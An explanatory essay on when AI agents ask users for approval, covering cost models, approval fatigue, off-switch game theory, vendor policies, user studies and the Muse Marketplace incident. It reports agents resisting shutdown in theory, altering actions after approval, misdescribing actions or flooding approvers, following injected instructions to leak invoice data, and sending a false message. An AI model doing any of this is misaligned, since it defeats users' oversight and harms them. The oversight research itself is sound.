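This assumes that someone knows *p*. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the user wants the ticket at 99.9% when it is really 99%. It calculates that asking would prevent a loss of only 12 cents, so it buys the ticket without asking. This is a realistic worry, since Rabanser and colleagues found that agents are poor at telling their own successes from their failures on general assistant tasks. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a guide for security managers, recommends requiring approval for actions with wide effects or no quick undo "however sure the AI sounds". In the model's terms, a designer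 who doesn't trust *p* can use *L* alone to decide when to require approval. *L* is also an estimate, but it doesn't depend on the assistant's guess about what the user wants.

### What a trivial question costs

If approval fatigue lowers the catch rate, each question makes the answers to the others less reliable.

Suppose a user gets ten requests a day like the one about the ticket and catches 60% of the bad ones. Asking prevents $12 of losses a day and uses $2 worth of the user's attention, a net gain of $10. The assistant then starts asking about 40 file moves a day as well, of which one in a hundred is unwanted and costs $1 to fix. If the user's catch rate drops to 30% with 50 requests a day, asking prevents $6 of losses on tickets and 12 cents on files, but uses $10 worth of attention. The user is then almost $4 a day worse off than if the assistant had never asked about anything.

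Attention spent on the file moves accounts for $8 of the damage. The other $6 comes from tickets that the user would previously have stopped, and assessing each file move separately would leave it out. The full cost of one more question is *c* plus the drop in *d* times the expected losses, (1 − *p*)*L*, on all other requests. An assistant that applies the simple rule to each action, using the current catch rate, will therefore ask too often.

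The 30% is invented, and the rate at which attention declines would have to be measured in experiments on people. The cost of a question probably falls too, since a reflexive tap takes about a second. At one cent a tap, asking about train tickets is worthwhile even with a 5% catch rate, but the user then gets 10 cents of protection from a question that would be worth $1.20 if they read it properly.

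One partial remedy is to interrupt less. Tom's Guide suggests telling a Dot to combine routine updates into one daily summary and to interrupt only for a decision that can't wait or a result that meets an agreed threshold, such as a price drop of 20%. *Tips for Leaders* recommends budgeting staff hours for approvals and having someone recheck a sample of them. The rechecks would also give an organisation a rough idea of its own catch rate.

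### When would an assistant choose to ask?

The model tells a designer when an assistant should ask. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied whether a machine that tries to do what is best for a person would choose to ask of its own accord. In their game, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's aim is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to them. Call this value *U*, and let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action of that value. The robot's incentive to wait is

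Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting or switching off.

If the human is perfectly rational, they allow the action exactly when it does them no harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because the human's answer gives the robot free information, which can't make its decision worse on average. With the train ticket, waiting is worth $4.95 and acting $2.95, so Δ is $2. The perfectly rational case is the earlier model with a catch rate of 100% and no cost of asking.

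The result changes when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, with π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)). At β = 0 the human is rational, and as β grows their answers approach a coin toss. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

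Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is how much more likely the human becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should wait for the human when it is very unsure and the human's answers reflect what is good for them. If the robot is confident and the human is erratic, the robot does better to go ahead, or to switch itself off if the action looks harmful.

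If β is $50 in the ticket example, the human stops 98% of the bad purchases but also refuses 47% of the good ones. Waiting is worth $2.56, less than the $2.95 from buying the ticket without asking. A user with approval fatigue makes the opposite mistake and approves nearly everything. If they approve everything, Δ is zero for any action that looks worthwhile, and even the slightest cost of asking tips the robot towards acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have, and shows that the robot's choice always depends on only five statistics.

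Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making a robot less sure of itself makes it more deferential, but that it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Doubt beyond that point makes it less useful. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from, as an assistant connected to thousands of apps would.

The proofs cover a single decision in which the human's answer is the robot's only way to learn more. If it has other sources of information, it might gain by disabling the switch, finding out more and then deciding. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) deals with a human and a machine that each know things the other doesn't. According to Overman and Bayati's summary in *The Oversight Game* (2025), such private information can lead even a machine that shares the human's goals to resist shutdown. Personal assistants often have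 private information, because they have read documents their users haven't.

Overman and Bayati's own game runs over many steps and gives the human a choice as well. At each step, the agent either acts ("play") or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks while the human is overseeing, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

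Under the paper's main theorem, if an agent gains by acting instead of asking at some point, the human can't lose by it. The proof assumes that a single shared function tracks whatever either player gains by changing their own behaviour, and that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked more often. A designer can satisfy both assumptions by giving the two players the same reward, but then the theorem is almost automatic, because anything that raises one player's reward raises the other's. It is harder to write a reward that captures what the user cares about. Small errors can also add up. If each player's reward strays from the shared one by up to κ per step, the bound on the human's loss is 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on future rewards. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 400κ.

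Overman and Bayati also prove that if the two players have any completely safe way to behave, there is one that needs the least asking and overseeing, and neither player can cut back alone without giving up safety. But a much worse outcome can also be stable. If the human never oversees, asking has a downside and changes nothing, so the agent has no reason to ask, and if the agent never asks, the human has no reason to oversee. An assistant that has stopped asking and a user who has stopped overseeing can therefore stay that way, however dangerous the actions are.

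Researchers built 144 scenarios in which an agent uses tools on vague instructions, such as placing a first trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance without being told what to buy or how much. After training on 114 of them, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky decision points and 3.9% of the safe ones in the other 30 scenarios. This shows that an agent can learn to ask selectively, but it is weak evidence about how this would work with people. A second language model played the human overseer, learning alongside the agent and never getting tired. The scenarios also guaranteed a safe next step whenever the agent asked and the overseer was watching, so the catch rate was in effect 100%.

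### How OpenAI's agents decide when to ask

The *Operator System Card* describes how OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator, handled actions according to how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator could search for shoes by itself but needed confirmation to buy them, send an email or delete a calendar event. OpenAI barred it from trading stocks altogether. These three levels roughly match acting, asking and holding back, and the expected loss mostly determines which one applies.

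Its successor, ChatGPT agent, came out in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company trained it to ask before finalising any action that affects the outside world. It did so in 91.0% of relevant test cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because many apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. It did better on critical actions, asking 100% of the time before financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages. It was less reliable at holding back, refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, in 89% of cases, compared with 98% for a version of Operator.

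These figures measure only whether the agent asks, which is one of the two parts of *d* in the model. If an agent asks in 91% of the cases where it should, and the user stops 60% of the unwanted actions they are asked about, only about 55% of unwanted actions get stopped. The figures also don't account for unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% even though it would be too annoying to use.

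ChatGPT agent kept Operator's watch mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI now labels its launch post for the product, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated. Watch mode could confirm that the user was present but not that they were paying attention, and it made supervising the agent take about as much effort as doing the task by hand. Requiring the user to watch would defeat the purpose of a Dot, which is supposed to work while its owner does something else.

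Dots instead come with built-in rules for when to act and when to ask, and users can add their own. In an example from Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a Dot noticed that its user had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice and sent it once the user approved. Under the model, asking makes sense here because the benefit is large, the user can check the invoice at a glance, and a wrong one would be embarrassing. OpenAI says an action in a connected app may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. ChatGPT refuses some requests without showing an approval prompt, and it doesn't offer "Always allow" for actions that need additional safety review.

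Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes a simpler policy, under which the company's agent, Work, asks the user before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. The rule is easy to understand, and the agent is unlikely to bypass it by misjudging a risk. But it treats a calendar entry the same as an email to a client, so users get trivial questions that wear down their attention.

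ChatGPT Wallet also requires approval for every purchase, even one of $4. With the same probabilities as for the train ticket, a careful user's answer prevents an average loss of about 2 cents on that purchase, far less than the cost of the question. OpenAI apparently sees the problem, since The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that the company plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance.

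Rules based on the type of action can't cover every case, and OpenAI leaves some of the judgment to the model. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, received a major revision on 29 October 2026. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the spec in which a user has authorised the assistant to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The assistant must still stop over the bank details, presumably if they have changed, which is a common sign of fraud. The permission still stands, but the user is less likely to want this particular payment.

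In another example, a user tells the assistant to find a nearby restaurant and order chicken pad thai if it costs less than $20. The assistant has seen an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy. Under the Spec, it should ask whether to add a note about the allergy, rather than ignore what it knows or share health information without permission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the example odd because pad thai normally comes with peanuts, so someone with the allergy would be unlikely to order it. But that is a good reason to ask, since the meal may be for someone else or the old record may be wrong, and the question takes seconds. Mowshowitz also notes that the Spec's section on controlling side effects is now only a user-level principle, so users can explicitly override it.

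## Whether people notice a dangerous action when asked to approve it

The catch rates in the examples so far were invented. A user can stop an unwanted action only if they read the request, understand what the action will do and recognize that it is wrong. The software must also run only the action the user approved. If each of these four conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the user would stop 41% of unwanted actions.

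### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The most direct test of whether people read approval requests is an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

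Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of all permission prompts, most of them presumably harmless. The two groups are different, but after 50 prompts testers seem to have scrutinized dangerous commands hardly more than users scrutinize routine ones.

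Careless testers may account for some of that decline. People who click through prompts without reading them reach their fiftieth sooner, so they may have been overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late. Anthropic does not mention controlling for this.

At these catch rates, asking about the $200 train ticket would be worth its cost early in a session but not after 50 prompts.

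### Would people take more care with their own email?

Anthropic had an interest in people scoring badly, because that makes its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, look better. It published the experiment in the post announcing the reviewer as the default. Still, the independent developer Simon Willison, who wanted more outside confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, readily accepted that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe.

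The artificial setting could have biased the figure in either direction. The testers had no files or money of their own at stake, so they had less reason to read carefully. Some may have noticed the command and approved it anyway because it was only a test. But people who know they are being evaluated probably take more care than usual, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes are subtle.

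A shell command is also harder to read than an email, so people might be better at noticing dangerous actions by a personal assistant. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In the study, 303 people each completed three of nine scenarios, including email and travel planning, with AI agents. The researchers had rigged every agent to work against its user. In the email scenario, the agent sent out private information in an automatic reply and then deleted the evidence.

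Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked the participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes. The rate of yes answers was 8.6% with only a general notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder on every response from the agent, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the user at a suspicious output. The alert helped more when the output was easy to check, raising the rate from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters but only from 9.3% to 15% for email.

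These participants were not approving individual actions, so the figures aren't strictly catch rates. The paper also gives two different sets of sizes for its three groups, which is a reason to be cautious about the smaller differences. But Li and colleagues asked people what they had noticed instead of inferring it from what they refused, and the results were about as bad. Everyday tasks do not seem to make people much more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel, participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

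### What a 97% approval rate does and doesn't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people notice dangerous actions. Suppose 3% of the actions an agent proposes are unwanted. A perfectly attentive user would approve 97%, and so would someone who never read anything and refused 3% at random. The approval rate depends both on how often the agent proposes something unwanted and on how often the user catches it. The experiment with the testers could separate the two because everyone except the person answering knew in advance which command was bad.

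Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. The users and the product are the same in both cases, so a general reluctance to say no or a general faith in Claude can't explain the difference. A plan usually arrives while the user is still thinking about the task and can compare it with what they had in mind. Permission prompts often arrive in the middle of a project, when the user is thinking about something else.

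Part of the difference is that a plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. The 39% therefore shows that people answer properly when a question seems worth their time. The experiment did not test whether they would spot one dangerous step in an otherwise sensible plan.

Approval fatigue shows more clearly in how users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Many of these users are probably tired of the prompts, though some may be working in an isolated environment where little can go wrong.

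### How repetition wears down attention

Security researchers saw the same thing long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this work. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens Android phones showed before installing an app. In a 2010 field experiment by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, people tended to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it looked like familiar boilerplate.

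People heed some web browser warnings about insecure connections, and the design of the warning matters a good deal. In a large 2013 field study, Akhawe and Felt found that people clicked past about 70% of these warnings in Chrome and only about a third in Firefox. Wang and colleagues write that people click through more than 90%, which is probably too high as a general rule.

AI agents ask for approval far more often than browsers show warnings. Wang and colleagues note that one request to a coding agent, such as "refactor the authentication module", can trigger dozens of permission prompts. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) describe trying five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time.

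Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they deal with permission prompts, and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another described generating code three hours before a deadline without reading any of it.

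About 77% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. If these answers are accurate, a dangerous request should get more attention than an average one. But a person has to look at a request to see that it is dangerous, and Anthropic's testers mostly missed a clearly dangerous command.

People are also poor judges of their own vigilance. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. In Li and colleagues' study, three-quarters of participants said beforehand that they often check an AI's output, but they noticed no more attacks than the others. The respondents to Salerno's survey were also volunteers, many from online communities for software development and AI agents, so they may care more about permissions than most people do.

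Salerno and colleagues conclude from the interviews that people may click "allow" repeatedly because of habit or a deadline rather than preference. Software that learns permissions from past approvals could therefore keep allowing actions that a user approved only out of fatigue.

### Requests that hide what the action will do

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from an approval request what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, or of flaws that would let them. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. Some reports involved both. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allowed any code in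 the script to run.

A personal assistant's requests read more like ordinary language, but they can hide as much. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable. The user would have to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier to see that sending it breaks their rule.

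Some errors are hard to recognize even when the reviewer can see all of the work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with basic Python skills supervised a coding agent and could inspect, test and change whatever it wrote. On some tasks, the researchers planted a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants failed to fix 43 of 71 such mistakes. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

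Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others. Beginners resolved 17% of the mistakes and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that users of a personal assistant will judge its actions best in areas they know well, such as their own calendar, and worse when the actions involve things like insurance terms or an unfamiliar bank account number.

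Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a failure they could see, such as a failed check, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, but the pattern is worrying for approval requests, since a user may answer hundreds of harmless ones between two dangerous ones.

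### Telling people what an action will do

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval request leads to better decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each person one of four versions of an approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions about email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's stated rules.

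The basic version gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a complete log of the agent's steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a plain statement, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. The reader had to decide whether this broke the rule.

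| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts with a statement of the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The plain statement seems to have helped further, but with 20 people per version, the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either version. As people approved fewer unsafe actions, they also refused slightly more harmless ones.

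Even with the short description, these volunteers caught 45% of unsafe actions, over three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The tasks were different, but the most likely explanation is that the volunteers paid more attention. They had only 12 decisions to make, their only job was to approve or deny, and half the proposals were unsafe. Clearer requests help only users who read them, and someone who gets one unsafe request among hundreds has little reason to spend 33 seconds on each.

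Reading time also limits when a detailed request is worthwhile. At $24 an hour, the fourth version costs about 22 cents to read and the first about 11. For the $200 ticket with a 1% chance of error, the fourth version is better because it prevents an average loss of about $1.52, compared with 90 cents for the first. For a $20 purchase with the same chance of error, neither version prevents enough loss to justify the time spent reading it. These figures assume that people read as carefully as the volunteers did.

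An interruption can make people look, but it can also reassure them. Li and colleagues found that participants who missed the attack despite reminders or alerts often trusted the agent more afterwards. One said the alert had improved their overall sense of safety. Oversight can help, though. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people do eight online tasks themselves and watch OpenAI's Operator do eight others, with the option to stop it. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages, but it also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort.

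Another option is to let the user review what the agent did before it becomes final. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes, shows the user which files it added, altered or deleted, and applies the changes only if the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. This works well for a reorganised folder, but it can't undo a sent email or make the agent unread a secret, so the file system still asks the user before giving access to sensitive files.

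### Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

A user can judge a request correctly and still get a different action. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten software packages that developers use to build or connect agents. For eight of them, they could measure whether an approval applied only to the exact action the user had seen. In four of those eight, someone with access to the paused task or another part of the program could change the action after the user had approved it.

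They also tested a form in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. The connected tool writes the text the user sees. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through once the user accepted.

Kodathala and colleagues propose a remedy called effect binding, based on a rule in European payments law that the code approving an online payment must be valid only for the amount and recipient on the screen. In their system, a separate server that the agent can't control sits between the agent and the user's accounts. The server turns each proposed action into a standard description that includes every recipient, amount and other detail, then computes a digest from it, a short code that changes if any detail changes.

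The server then builds a card from the same description and shows it on the user's phone. The agent can add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest with a passkey, and the server runs the stored action. If the agent sends different details after the approval, nothing runs.

In one test, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds an attacker's address as a hidden recipient. The agent's description leaves out that address, while the card lists both recipients in its title. Kodathala and colleagues showed both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card.

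Across 23 such attacks, the models caught 30% when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless actions, but most of these refusals were due to placeholder text the researchers had used instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

No people took part in these tests. Besides the language models, Kodathala and colleagues used simple programs to stand in for human approvers. When the agent lied about what it was doing and the simulated approver compared the whole card with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with a card the agent had written and 3% with the trusted card. The researchers say this approver is better than any person. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation. With that approver, the trusted card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation,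 after which attacks succeeded 5% of the time.

Even the study's "careless" approver approves without reading only 30% of the time. Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command 86% of the time, so the benefit for real users is probably much smaller than these results suggest. The server enforces the protection against changes after approval, so it doesn't depend on the user's attention, but the protection against a lying agent works only if someone reads the card.

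An agent can also send requests until the user gives in. Kodathala and colleagues could test this in seven packages, and none of them limited the number of requests in a single run. Their own system allows only one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals, but flooding a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded between 45% and 60% of the time.

Effect binding specifies exactly what a user has approved, but it is less clear how much a refusal rules out. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had set. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to say whether they are refusing one action, such as opening a file of passwords, or everything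 that would require those passwords.

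## Permission given in advance

In September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, including a Logitech keyboard for CA$15. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs what happened from Robb's screenshots. A buyer agreed to collect the keyboard between 8 and 10 p.m., reached Robb's building at about 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the sale. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name before it told Robb anything.

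In his first posts, reported in TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Robb accused Muse of giving out his address and accepting a low offer without permission. He corrected part of this account after going through the records with Meta's team. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, Muse had asked him for one-time or permanent permission to message buyers, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included his pickup address. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* adds that Muse sent the address to everyone who made an offer.

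The accounts differ on where the address came from. SMARTmania reports that Robb entered it himself, while an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News says it was on the Marketplace profile he had let Muse access. Either way, Robb had supplied the address, and his permission covered the messages that revealed it, but he had expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer. Muse also apparently suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another item, which "Allow Always" doesn't explain. Meta acknowledged that as the agent's error.

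### The scope of a standing permission

The scope of a standing permission is the set of actions it approves in advance. It depends on which action the permission covers, who may receive the result, how much money is involved, which task the action serves and how long the permission lasts. Robb's permission was broad in nearly all of these respects.

| | Robb's permission, as reported | A narrower alternative |
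|---|---|---|
| Action | Send messages | Answer questions about the item, but ask before giving the address or agreeing a pickup |
| Recipient | Anyone who made an offer | Anyone asking about the keyboard |
| Amount | No limit reported for the keyboard | At least CA$12 |
| Task | Marketplace sales | The keyboard listing |
| Period | Until he withdrew it | One week |

Under the narrower rule, Robb would have had to answer perhaps one question per sale, at a point when he could easily do so. Most of the protection comes from defining the action more precisely. "Send messages" describes what the software does, but Muse's messages disclosed an address, closed a deal and made a false statement. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* attributes the problem to the gap between permission for a task and approval of each action within it. Robb had approved a type of action, sending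 messages, but that type was still too broad.

### Does a click authorise what the user did not foresee?

There is a case for holding Robb to his choice, since "Always" is a plain word and he tests technology for a living. Other people also need to be able to rely on messages sent from someone's account. The buyer drove for half an hour because of those messages, and nobody had told him that software was writing them. Human agents raise the same problem, and the law often binds a person to a deal their agent made with apparent authority, even if the agent ignored private instructions. That rule protects the buyer, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between Robb and Meta.

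The case against is that people consent only to what they could reasonably understand from the request. Meta advertises that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email. Someone who had read that could reasonably expect a check before Muse gave their home address to a stranger. Meta could also have prevented the mistake far more easily than its users, who have to work out for themselves that every buyer who makes an offer will get the address. It could show the template beside the "Allow Always" button, with a line warning them of this.

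Meta's review found no breach of Robb's privacy settings, but those settings may not have expressed what Robb wanted. Robb deserves some blame for granting a permanent permission without finding out what it covered. Meta deserves more because it designed the request. According to Robb, Meta has promised to explain the scope more clearly. The "Yep I'm here!" message is entirely the product's fault, since Robb's permission to send messages did not cover false ones. Robb has suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse", which would at least have warned the buyer.

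The records showed what Robb had clicked, but a dispute between Meta and Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., is still open. Aten found that Muse's Mac app could read his text messages, and he is certain he never allowed it. Meta's spokesperson says a user would first have to turn on two separate settings. Aten replies that even if he turned them on without realizing it, a system that surprises people like this is badly designed.

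### Rules that send the decision back to the user

If people wrote their own rules before the assistant started, they might choose more carefully than Robb did. Ting Yan tested this in August 2026 in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised the same scripted day, in which an assistant sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up afterwards. It proposed 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach:

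- calling the airport to confirm the flight
- adding $12 travel insurance
- buying a $25 lounge pass
- permanently deleting an old timesheet
- posting publicly that the user was travelling
- reading bank transactions
- reading private messages

One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5, which let eight actions through and sent ten to the user. The third group set four rules at the start, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

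| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection against overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less of it than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The automated reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to users, who approved nearly half of them, so the 53.9% block rate under automated review reflects the users'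 decisions, not the reviewer's own catch rate.

The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions proposed to this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 went back to the user, who approved 133 by hand. Those 133 made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

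Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. Choosing "never" for all four categories would have blocked every overreach action, but also six of the 11 requested ones, including the ride to the airport. Private information was the exception, because nothing the user had requested that day required it. Even so, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" for that category and went on to approve 32 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages. If those 23 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked about 53% of overreach without affecting the requested tasks.

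It is less clear why this group said yes so often. This may be partly because the strictest people had chosen "never" and so were not asked. But the total of 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked, so this can't explain the weaker protection overall. Perhaps people felt that writing rules had already dealt with the danger. Some also changed their minds after Yan asked them, before the task, whether the assistant should ever do certain things unprompted. In 56 cases, someone answered "never" but later got a request for that action under an "ask" rule, and 24 of these requests were approved.

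The study has serious limits. It lasted about 11 minutes, involved no real money or messages, and used four coarse categories. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the results can't show that writing rules causes people to approve more. Assignment was random only at first, because Yan later recruited 19 of the 35 people in the own-rules group specifically for that group. Among the earlier participants, the gap between the own-rules and per-action approval groups was 25 points, so the late recruits didn't create the result, but only 16 of those participants had written rules.

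Participants felt equally in control under all three designs. A product that lets users write rules could therefore feel safe to them without protecting them any better.

### Why these participants did better than the coding testers

People who were asked to approve each action in Yan's study stopped 59.6% of the overreach, while Anthropic's coding testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The results are compatible because the tasks were so different.

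Yan's participants, like the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, had nothing to do except supervise, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish. A large share of the requests Yan's participants saw were unwanted. Their instructions compared the job to overseeing a new assistant, and the requests used plain language, such as "Read your private messages". Five of the eight questions they answered beforehand described an assistant doing something nobody had asked for, which probably made them more wary. They also had little time to get tired, since they saw only 18 requests.

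The figures don't quite measure the same thing, either. It is hard to think of a good reason to approve a clearly dangerous command, but someone might approve travel insurance because they want it. In the per-action group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport, and few of them would call that a mistake. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68% of overreach. They also let through 94% of the requested actions, so they weren't refusing at random.

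So 59.6% is closer to what people can do when supervising is their only job, and 13.6% is closer to what happens when requests interrupt other work, as most of a personal assistant's requests will.

### How programmers widen their permissions

Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any requests, and mostly chose to be asked for approval. Programmers tend to write rules after hundreds of requests, and use them to avoid being asked. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

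About 5% of users have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that allows an interpreter, such as the program that runs Python code. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent, because a Python script can delete or upload files just as a shell command can. If both percentages refer to all active users, as they seem to, almost everyone who has written a rule lets the assistant do nearly anything.

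Instead of setting rules, many users click "don't ask again" or use bypass mode, which turns off the permission checks. At Gusto, a payroll company, fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely before it adopted automated review.

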